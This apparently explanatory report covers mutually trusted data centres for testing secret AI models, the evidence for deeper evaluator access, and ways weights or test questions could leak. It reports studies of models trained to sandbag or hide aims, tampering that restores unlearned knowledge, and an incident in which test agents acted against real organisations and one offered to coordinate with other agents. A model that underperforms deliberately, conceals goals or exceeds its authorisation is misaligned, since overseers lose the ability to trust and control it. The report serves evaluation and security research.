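# Evaluator access and security in mutually trusted data centres for AI evaluation

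## What is a mutually trusted data centre?

A mutually trusted data centre is a computing facility in which two parties who distrust each other can both work with secret data, because both think it very unlikely that the data will leak. The idea comes from research on checking compliance with rules on artificial intelligence (AI). One use would be to let one party, the evaluator, test the secret model of another, the developer. Papers on treaty verification call the evaluator the Verifier and the developer the Prover. The developer and evaluator might be a company and an outside testing body, or two governments.

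Suppose that a government institute wants to know whether a model built in a rival country could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model refuses to answer, the institute learns very little, because developers train models to decline such requests and a modest amount of further training can often undo this. So the institute wants to retrain the model and ask again. The developer fears theft, because someone who can retrain a model freely usually has access to a copy of it. The institute also wants to keep its questions secret. Specialists spent months writing them, and a hostile reader could work out from them which steps towards a weapon the institute's government considers hard. A developer who saw the questions could also train its next model to do badly on them.

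### How deep an evaluator can look

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights can run or retrain the model on their own machines without paying for the original training. Developers who worry about theft during an evaluation are mostly worried about the weights.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes to turn an input into an answer. They differ for every input and are lost afterwards unless someone records them. Researchers study them for information that the answer leaves out, such as signs that the model has detected that it is being tested.

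Access depth is how much of all this an evaluator may see or change. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a paying customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the activations from a few layers. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything, including the weights, and can retrain the model. The institute in the example wants white-box access, but the developer would much prefer to grant only black-box access.

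### The proposal

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a future in which governments have agreed to limit AI development and need to check on each other. It describes two uses for a trusted data centre. A country could hand over the records of a training run, and the facility would repeat parts of the run to confirm that it happened as declared. The facility could also host evaluations. The first use is the older idea, and Scher and Thiergart credit it to earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Shavit.

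They set three requirements for the evaluations. The first is model authenticity, meaning that the model being tested is the same one that the developer trained or deployed. Without it, a developer could submit a weaker model to get a favourable result. The usual remedy starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The developer publishes the code early, and if it later substitutes other weights, the codes will not match. A trusted data centre does not help much with this requirement, which needs its own solution. Scher and Thiergart concede that it may be hard to ensure that the model is the right one in such a facility.

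The developer must also keep its weights and code secret, and the evaluator must keep its test questions secret. The facility exists to meet this requirement. Scher and Thiergart describe a facility from which neither the details of the model nor the tests can leak, and in which the developer cannot fake the results.

Finally, the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. A model may have abilities that the evaluator fails to draw out, because the evaluator lacks time or access or because nobody has yet found the right technique. The developer may have made the model underperform deliberately, and a sufficiently capable model might underperform on its own. Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as a set of mostly narrow technical problems and effective testing as a long scientific effort, and they doubt that evaluations will be able to determine how much risk very advanced systems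 pose.

The need for effective tests makes it difficult to keep a model's weights secret. If a fixed list of questions were enough, the developer could keep the weights on its own premises and run the model on the questions there, under some form of supervision. But if a good test involves retraining the model or reading its activations, the evaluator needs close access to the weights the developer is protecting.

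### Guarded rooms or sealed chips

The main alternative to a trusted building is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even an operator with full administrator rights should be unable to read or alter what happens inside it. Outsiders can check what is running in the TEE through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software and each party compares it with the software they agreed on. These protections depend on the chip, its firmware and the supporting programs, which are together called the trusted computing base. A fault in any of them can undo the protections.

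A TEE can protect the two parties only after they agree on what may happen in it. They must settle the approved code, which is the exact programs that may run on the protected data, and the permitted information flows, which are rules about who may learn what, in what form and in what quantity. This is manageable for a simple test, in which a program puts several hundred hidden questions to the model, grades the answers and releases one score. Both parties can read the program and check that it releases only the score.

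An evaluator retraining a model tries one set of training examples, finds that the model still refuses, looks at some of its answers, changes the examples and starts again. In a TEE, each new program could need a new approval. Someone must also have decided beforehand whether the evaluator may look at those answers, and how many. The parties might instead approve an allow-list of permitted operations and let the evaluator write any program that uses only those, but they would have to agree on the list.

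Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors working in a strongly secured, mutually trusted data centre may be the better choice when an evaluation needs retraining or access to internals, because the inspectors get substantial access and can decide what to do next as they go. They do not rule out TEEs for such work, but they expect "substantial complexity" in specifying the approved code and what the evaluator may learn.

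Throughout their report, they argue that physical access can often take the place of immature verification technology. For example, an inspector who has permission can read the code that a data centre is running without any new technology. A low-technology version of the trusted data centre would have on-site staff with little outside contact, and would tightly limit how much information can leave the premises. One way to enforce such limits is an air gap, which means the data centre has no network connection to the outside world. The political obstacles to these measures would be greater than the engineering ones.

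Their estimates, which they call rough, reflect this. They rate the feasibility of both routes as medium and give one to four years for evaluations in TEEs and one to six years for a mutually trusted data centre. The second range is wide because nobody knows whether the facility would need new, more secure chips or could use existing ones if enough guards protected them. The estimates date from November 2024 and assume that someone does the work.

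A mutually trusted data centre also has a disadvantage compared with a TEE. A TEE, if it works, releases only what its rules allow, whereas an inspector who has spent a month with a model leaves with whatever he or she remembers. Choosing the data centre therefore shifts the hard problem from software to people, and whether that is an improvement depends a good deal on who those people work for.

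### Two settings, two kinds of attacker

In one setting, the developer is a company and the evaluator is an outside body, such as a non-profit laboratory or an agency of the company's own government. Their interests conflict, but they are usually subject to the same courts. A contract can bind the evaluator's staff, and employees who see the company cheat can report it. Discussing domestic regulation, Scher and Thiergart describe AI developers as generally less capable and more law-abiding than the states they worry about. They also observe that outside evaluations at the time relied almost entirely on trusting the developer not to act as an adversary.

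For rival states, Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the most advanced state attackers, with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. Such an attacker need not break into the data centre. It might have tampered with the processors years earlier in the supply chain, a possibility most security plans don't have to cover. It might also exploit a side channel, an unintended signal such as the timing or power use of a computation that reveals something about the data. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, already offered a TEE, but NVIDIA had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. A company and its evaluator might accept that weakness, but two hostile governments probably could not.

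States also have secrets to protect besides the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who enter a data centre to confirm how much computing power it holds and learn what security systems it uses. The same paper warns that verification can uncover properties of a model that nobody knew about. In a test between rivals, the other side would learn of the discovery too, which could add to its own capabilities.

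The settings overlap. A foreign intelligence service has reason to steal a company's weights, including while an evaluator has them, so even a company and an evaluator on excellent terms may need a building that can keep out a state. They can skip most of the work of protecting themselves from each other to that standard.

### Related proposals

Other researchers have described similar facilities under different names. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third country or an international institution would control it, and both parties would inspect and monitor it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that the evaluator supplies and operates while the developer supervises their use and restricts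 what leaves them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a guarded facility that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. Its design does not require any chip that both sides must trust.

These designs differ in how much people get to see. In Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre, automated programs do most of the checking and neither party has access to the other's data. Human assessors can be added, for instance when the automated checks give an unclear answer, but the developer must agree to what they see. Scher and Thiergart's inspectors, by contrast, would be there to explore. A facility could fit Harack and colleagues' description and still be useless to an institute that wants to retrain a model by trial and error.

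### Does one exist?

No mutually trusted data centre between rival states is publicly known as of early December 2026. Harack and colleagues thought in July 2025 that construction could plausibly begin immediately. But they also wrote that the main technical barriers were security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that mutual verification would make those problems harder. They consider whether such a facility can work to be a major crux for AI verification in general. Baker and colleagues listed building trusted clusters as an open challenge in the same month.

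In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of very advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Such a channel lets officials warn each other, but not test each other's models. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, found that the available verification methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing.

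The nearest precedents involve ordinary software. Harack and colleagues point to Microsoft and Huawei, which let governments examine sensitive material such as source code in tightly controlled physical environments. An evaluator who wanted to retrain a frontier model, rather than read code, would also need a large number of AI chips in the room. Both sides would have to trust those chips too, or find a way to manage without trusting them.

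## What does deeper access let evaluators find?

The most serious mistake in testing a model for dangerous abilities is to miss one, because the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs will make this mistake too often. Black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. Later experiments by several groups give strong support for deeper access in some tests and almost none in others.

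### From answers to weights

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can still run standard question sets and red-team the model, which means writing prompts designed to break its safeguards. These tests catch a model that misbehaves openly, but they cannot establish that the worst answer found is the worst the model would ever give. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe.

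A developer can make black-box tests much stronger without exposing the model's internals. It can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and let evaluators switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. It can also show them the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that these measures help evaluators avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. The chain of thought can also reveal that a model deliberately did badly, if it wrote down its intention to do so.

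Token probabilities guard against bad luck in sampling. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. If it would give a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has a 99% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear:

p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

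Here t₁ to tₙ are the answer's tokens, and each factor is the probability of a token given the ones before it. This method works only if the evaluator already knows which answer to look for.

Evaluators who can read a model's activations may learn something that its output conceals. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of activations, that researchers fit to tell two states apart, such as stating a truth and stating a falsehood. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally matches a recognisable concept. Evaluators can also use steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs, to see whether the model becomes more candid.

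Gradients measure how much a model's output would change if someone slightly altered an input or a weight. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how unusual gradient patterns can expose a backdoor that ordinary questions would not trigger. Gradients can also show which parts of an input most influenced a decision, and they let evaluators search for jailbreaks systematically.

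Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can reveal an ability that the model still has but does not show. If a few dozen examples bring the ability back, anyone else who can fine-tune the model could do the same, including someone who steals it.

An evaluator with the full weights can do all of this, and can also delete parts of the network or trace which components produce a behaviour, without waiting for the developer to build an interface for each test. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish this from "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. Evaluators should be able to find almost the same things with either kind of access. A mutually trusted data centre would try to provide de facto white-box access.

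### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need three things, and access to the model is only one of them. Another is information about the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's in-house test results and the model's safeguards. For in-house results, minimal information might be a statement that they do not contradict the evaluator's findings, while comprehensive information would include the full reports and transcripts.

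The third is time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues think that more of one of these can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities give firmer results from fewer samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time. But even complete documentation will not make a backdoor easy to find from the model's answers alone, and deeper access usually takes longer to use.

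They combine the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with visible reasoning, helpful-only versions, snapshots from training and filters that can be switched off | Topics in and out of the training data, system prompt, statements about in-house tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "best practice" |
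| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed in-house test methods | At least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator can define mathematically, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full in-house reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

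Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, whose weights the developer does not release.

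The terms in the last column come from the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code does not specify which kinds of access meet each standard. The table shows Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they warn that meeting the best-practice or state-of-the-art standard does not guarantee compliance.

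The Code may require more access than Charnock and colleagues' scheme implies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code's examples of adequate access include activations and gradients, which the scheme reserves for AL3. The Code also requires test methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning among the examples. A developer could therefore struggle to justify offering only AL1 for a high-risk model. The European Commission has had enforcement powers, including the power to request access to models, since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

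### Abilities that prompts fail to bring out

The clearest evidence for deeper access comes from Che and colleagues, who tested whether "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge, really removes it. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to suppress biological knowledge that could help someone do harm. They saved eight versions for each method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

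The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26%, about chance level, while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have reported that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

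On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models when compared with a set of prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Two of the five original prompt attacks were worded using gradients, so an evaluator with only black-box access would have had even weaker tools.

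Fine-tuning a model on biology papers probably recovers knowledge the model already had, rather than teaching it biology from the evaluator's training data, because the recovery is so fast. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. So little training could undo a thin layer of suppression but could hardly teach the model that much biology.

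Tampering results can also help evaluators assess models that outsiders will only ever reach through prompts. When Che and colleagues tried to predict how well the most effective prompt attack would work on a model, adding tampering results to results from other prompt attacks raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain was modest and came from one family of small models. A parallel experiment on jailbreaks, with only nine models, found no reliable correlation, although fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts.

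A model that withstands fine-tuning is not necessarily safe in any useful sense. One unlearning method resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, but damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that standardises such attacks, therefore measures both the harmfulness and the general usefulness of a model after tampering.

### Models that underperform on purpose

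Unlearned models do badly because someone tried to remove an ability. A harder case is sandbagging, in which a model conceals an ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest to see whether evaluators could detect it. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them, called Cedar and Oak, to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

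In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but it could not train anything. It correctly classified one of the five models. It suspected all three honest models and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar, which has 70 billion weights, to imitate a model with 8 billion, so its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker system. Because the red team had trained this behaviour in directly, Cedar could also do this without reasoning about it in writing.

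The activations did contain a clue. The blue team had fitted probes to tell honest from dishonest statements, and these gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in an honest model, and they did not work at all on Oak. The team had no way to tell a good reading from a bad one, so it largely ignored the probes.

The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The team fine-tuned the model on a single correct worked answer from a test, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team identified it. The team also cleared one of the honest models but lost confidence in its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two right out of five. Later analysis found that the same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges, the only test on which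 Oak was underperforming. The team had run out of time to try it, which supports Charnock and colleagues' decision to count time separately.

Fine-tuning also improved some honest models, one by 10 points on a difficult science test. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing underperformance than at proving it. That is enough for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, because only the score after training matters, but an evaluator who wants to accuse a developer of cheating would need more evidence.

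The method requires someone to supply a correct answer to the test. The institute in the biological weapons example would have to put some of its secret material into the training data, because it could not count on harmless substitutes. Training on other tasks helped against Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not against selective underperformance like Oak's. Training the models not to refuse had no effect.

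Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms of its own accord. Their study had one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Black-box methods mostly worked in the trial round, where the red team made only a token effort, so their success seems to depend heavily on how hard someone has tried to fool the evaluator.

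### When asking works as well as looking inside

Evaluators may also want to know what a model is inclined to do, for example whether it secretly favours one country. The case for deep access is weaker here. Marks and colleagues ran an early contest in 2025 in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it. That result was encouraging for auditors in general, but later studies that compared individual tools have mostly found that conversation with the model works better.

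*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It used 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained not to admit it. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

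The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied text openings, the target model continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

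The agent was partly at fault, because its tools often distracted it. When it steered models towards honesty, they produced false confessions to misdeeds they had no tendency to commit, and the agent wasted time on these. Its success rate with that tool was 22.3%. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same signals. But on the hardest group of models to audit, no tool, whether black-box or white-box, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

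Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, got a similar result with models that used a secret but denied knowing it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. Prefilling succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Reading the models' activations also helped, but less.

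In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box methods looked far better in one of the settings. The researchers attributed this to their training data, which was so narrow that it left unnaturally clear traces in the activations. The effect disappeared when they added unrelated conversations to the data. Researchers nearly always test white-box tools on models they have altered themselves, so the same flaw could inflate other results. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to read than models that developed a bad tendency gradually.

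Automated auditors can also do well. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten implanted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this test was much easier than the one Taylor and colleagues' blue team failed.

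Black-box access in these experiments often includes more than a paying customer gets. Having the model continue a text outside the chat format, or write the user's side of the conversation, requires a special interface but not access to the weights or activations, so a developer can offer it at little risk.

### Which questions need depth?

Black-box access is enough to find out how a released product treats its users, whether its safeguards stop known attacks, and whether it misbehaves openly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box testing has the advantage of showing how a system would behave in practice, and that it works on any model regardless of design. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and considers when evaluators need more.

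Evaluators need deeper access when a low score might be misleading. To find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed, or what a thief could do with stolen weights, they have to be able to fine-tune the model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is part of AL2, achieved the most in both Che and colleagues' and Taylor and colleagues' experiments. The experiments offer much less support for the additional access in AL3.

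Hidden aims fall in between. Activations have produced useful leads, but none reliable enough to settle a case alone. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' examples, a sparse autoencoder picked up features related to AI policy. The agent then asked about the subject and found a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two black-box tools uncovered it in 15. A lead like this is useful only if the evaluator is free to follow it up with an unplanned test.

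Some questions concern the developer more than the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access should match the confidence an audit is meant to provide. At the highest of their four levels, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Access to the weights alone would not be enough for this, since the evidence also includes staff interviews and records of how the company used its computing power. Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels unfeasible in January 2026.

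Evaluators can fine-tune a model without having a copy of its weights. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators submit training examples through an interface, as some companies already do for customers. However, this lets the developer read the examples, which a company's usual testing partner might accept but an institute testing a rival state's model could not.

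## What can leak during an evaluation?

Fine-tuning a model through the developer's interface exposes the evaluator's training examples to the developer, and whatever the evaluator gets back may reveal some of the developer's secrets. How much either side should worry depends mostly on the size of the secret and on who is trying to get it.

### What each side has to lose

The weights are the developer's largest secret and usually its most valuable one. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how to protect them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture (the number and size of its layers and how they connect) and enough computing power to run it.

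The architecture is harder to protect than the weights. Many employees need to know it, and as RAND points out, it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". Someone who stole the weights might also be able to infer the architecture from them.

Training methods can be just as compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later trains, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. Some of the most important methods are simple enough to pass on in a casual conversation. An evaluator with white-box access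 may learn some of them without being told, because a model's weights can reveal techniques used to make it.

Evaluators also learn where a model's safeguards fail. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters will learn which harmful things it can do and how to bypass the filters. Attackers could use that knowledge against the released product. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack.

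The evaluator's secrets are its questions, the correct answers and its methods, including the examples it uses for fine-tuning and the activations it checks for signs of deception. All of this fits in small files. For example, 300 questions of 100 words each take up about 180 kilobytes as plain text, less than a typical phone photo.

### How much data a thief would have to move

A model with one trillion weights, each taking up one byte (eight bits), occupies 1 terabyte (TB). If the evaluator may take away only a thousand yes-or-no verdicts, those verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The weights are eight billion times larger, so they cannot leave this way.

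Written answers are also small. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that compressed text takes about two bytes per token. An evaluator who collected a million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, would leave with 2 megabytes (MB), or 1/500,000 of the model's size.

Activations take up far more space. Suppose that the model has 100 layers and that each layer produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token:

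16,384 × 2 bytes × 100 layers = 3,276,800 bytes ≈ 3.3 MB per token

1 TB ÷ 3,276,800 bytes per token ≈ 305,000 tokens

A test of 305 questions with 1,000-token answers would produce as much activation data as the size of the entire model. Gradients can be even larger, because a full set contains one number for every weight. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a single set for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, takes up about 1.34 TB.

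| What leaves the facility | Size | Amount that equals 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 1 bit each | 8 trillion verdicts |
| Text | About 2 bytes per token | 500 billion tokens |
| Probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes each | 200 KB per token | 5 million tokens |
| Raw activations from all 100 layers | 3.3 MB per token | 305,000 tokens |
| Gradients for all weights, at one byte each | 1 TB per set | 1 set |

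A terabyte of activations does not contain the weights, but a limit on outgoing data high enough to allow the raw activations from an ordinary test would also let someone take out the weights disguised as activations. The developer can avoid this by having the evaluator analyse the activations inside the facility and take away only the findings. For example, a probe can reduce 3.3 MB of activations to one number.

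A limit on speed works in the same way as a limit on volume. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a connection that carries five kilobits per second. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years to pass through it. The trillion-weight model would take about 50 years, and would be obsolete by then. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already limits outgoing data as part of its security for advanced models.

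The same connection would carry a 4 KB description of the architecture in under seven seconds. At one bit per second, the transfer would still take only about nine hours. The most basic details, which are the layer width, the number of layers and the vocabulary size, take up less than 50 bits in total. A dishonest evaluator could leak them through a thousand yes-or-no verdicts by designing the tests so that the pattern of answers encodes the numbers. To protect secrets this small, the parties have to examine what the outgoing data could mean as well as how much of it there is, and track the total over repeated tests.

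### What token probabilities have revealed

Outsiders have already learned architectural details from a model's outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, using only token probabilities and settings available to ordinary customers. This confirmed for the first time that the models' widths (the number of values each layer passes to the next) were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the exact width of the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction of the last layers, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder to use.

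Wider models often have more weights, so a competitor could use a model's width to estimate its size. The last layer is a small part of the model and cannot answer questions without the rest. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) notes that nobody has extended the method to deeper layers and argues that the outputs contain too little information to do so, because many different inner layers would produce identical outputs. In a toy network, 87.5% of the numbers in one inner component could change without affecting the output. One researcher's analysis of a tiny network does not prove the same for commercial models, but it suggests that token probabilities reveal much less about a model than its weights would.

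Withholding token probabilities does not always prevent leakage. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovered a mathematically equivalent copy of a small public model's last layer from an interface that showed only which tokens the model chose. An evaluator may be able to send more queries than a customer, with fewer restrictions. A developer who grants AL2 access, which includes token probabilities, should probably assume the evaluator can work out the model's width.

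Token scores can also reveal the evaluator's secrets. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images and examined the scores of the most likely tokens. The scores revealed details of the image unrelated to the question, sometimes as much as direct readings of the model's internal state did. A developer that receives such scores to check a result may therefore learn something about a hidden test question.

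Ordinary text can leak in a similar way. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write a story. A second model could then match stories to secret words better than chance. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told one of a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's harmless answers carry some information about a secret in its prompt even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. A free-text summary by a model that has seen the test questions could therefore leak information about them that a person checking the summary would not notice. Reporting results in a short form with a few numbers is safer.

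### Routes that bypass the approved results

Logs can leak information and are easy to overlook. If the developer's servers record every request, a remote test leaves the evaluator's questions on the developer's machines. Tlaie and Farrell describe how someone might accidentally post or log an evaluation's access key publicly, allowing anyone who found it to query the model. Even a record of how often people opened certain data can reveal patterns in their work.

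Side channels are harder to find. MIRI lists radio emissions, sound, vibration, power cables and cooling water among the possible carriers. Published experiments have sent data at speeds from about one kilobit to 17 megabits per second, although the fastest required purpose-built transmitters. At 17 megabits per second, 1 TB would leave in about five and a half days, so limiting network traffic does little to prevent leaks unless the facility also suppresses side channels. The survey estimates that a guarded facility could hold them to a few kilobits per second at reasonable cost, which is much easier than stopping all leakage. But this estimate is based on three weeks of research and assumes a cheat who must avoid being caught even once, whereas someone stealing weights might not mind if the victim finds out afterwards.

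Information can leak through what evaluators remember. An evaluator can easily remember an architecture or an unusual training method, though not a terabyte of data. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently ranked threats involving people highest, including employees who say too much in casual conversation or at conferences.

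People can also carry weights out of the building on storage devices. Limits on network traffic do not stop someone from copying the weights onto a memory card, which can hold 1 TB and is the size of a fingernail, or walking out with a storage drive. RAND found 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and bribery to armed break-ins. Its main conclusion was that strong protection against one category does little against the others.

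### The model under test

A model that can run programs and reach the internet can send information out by itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. In ten runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

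The connection was open from the start, so the agents had not broken out of their test environment. Their unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

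A test system can also be connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had built the test environments, and the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. So the cables and settings need to be checked even when everybody involved believes a system is offline.

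AISI and Anthropic describe attacks on outsiders, not thefts of weights or test questions. But a model being tested can read the evaluator's questions, and an AI agent that helps with a white-box test may also be able to read the weights. An air gap would prevent the model or agent from sending this information over the internet, but it would make some hacking tests less realistic.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

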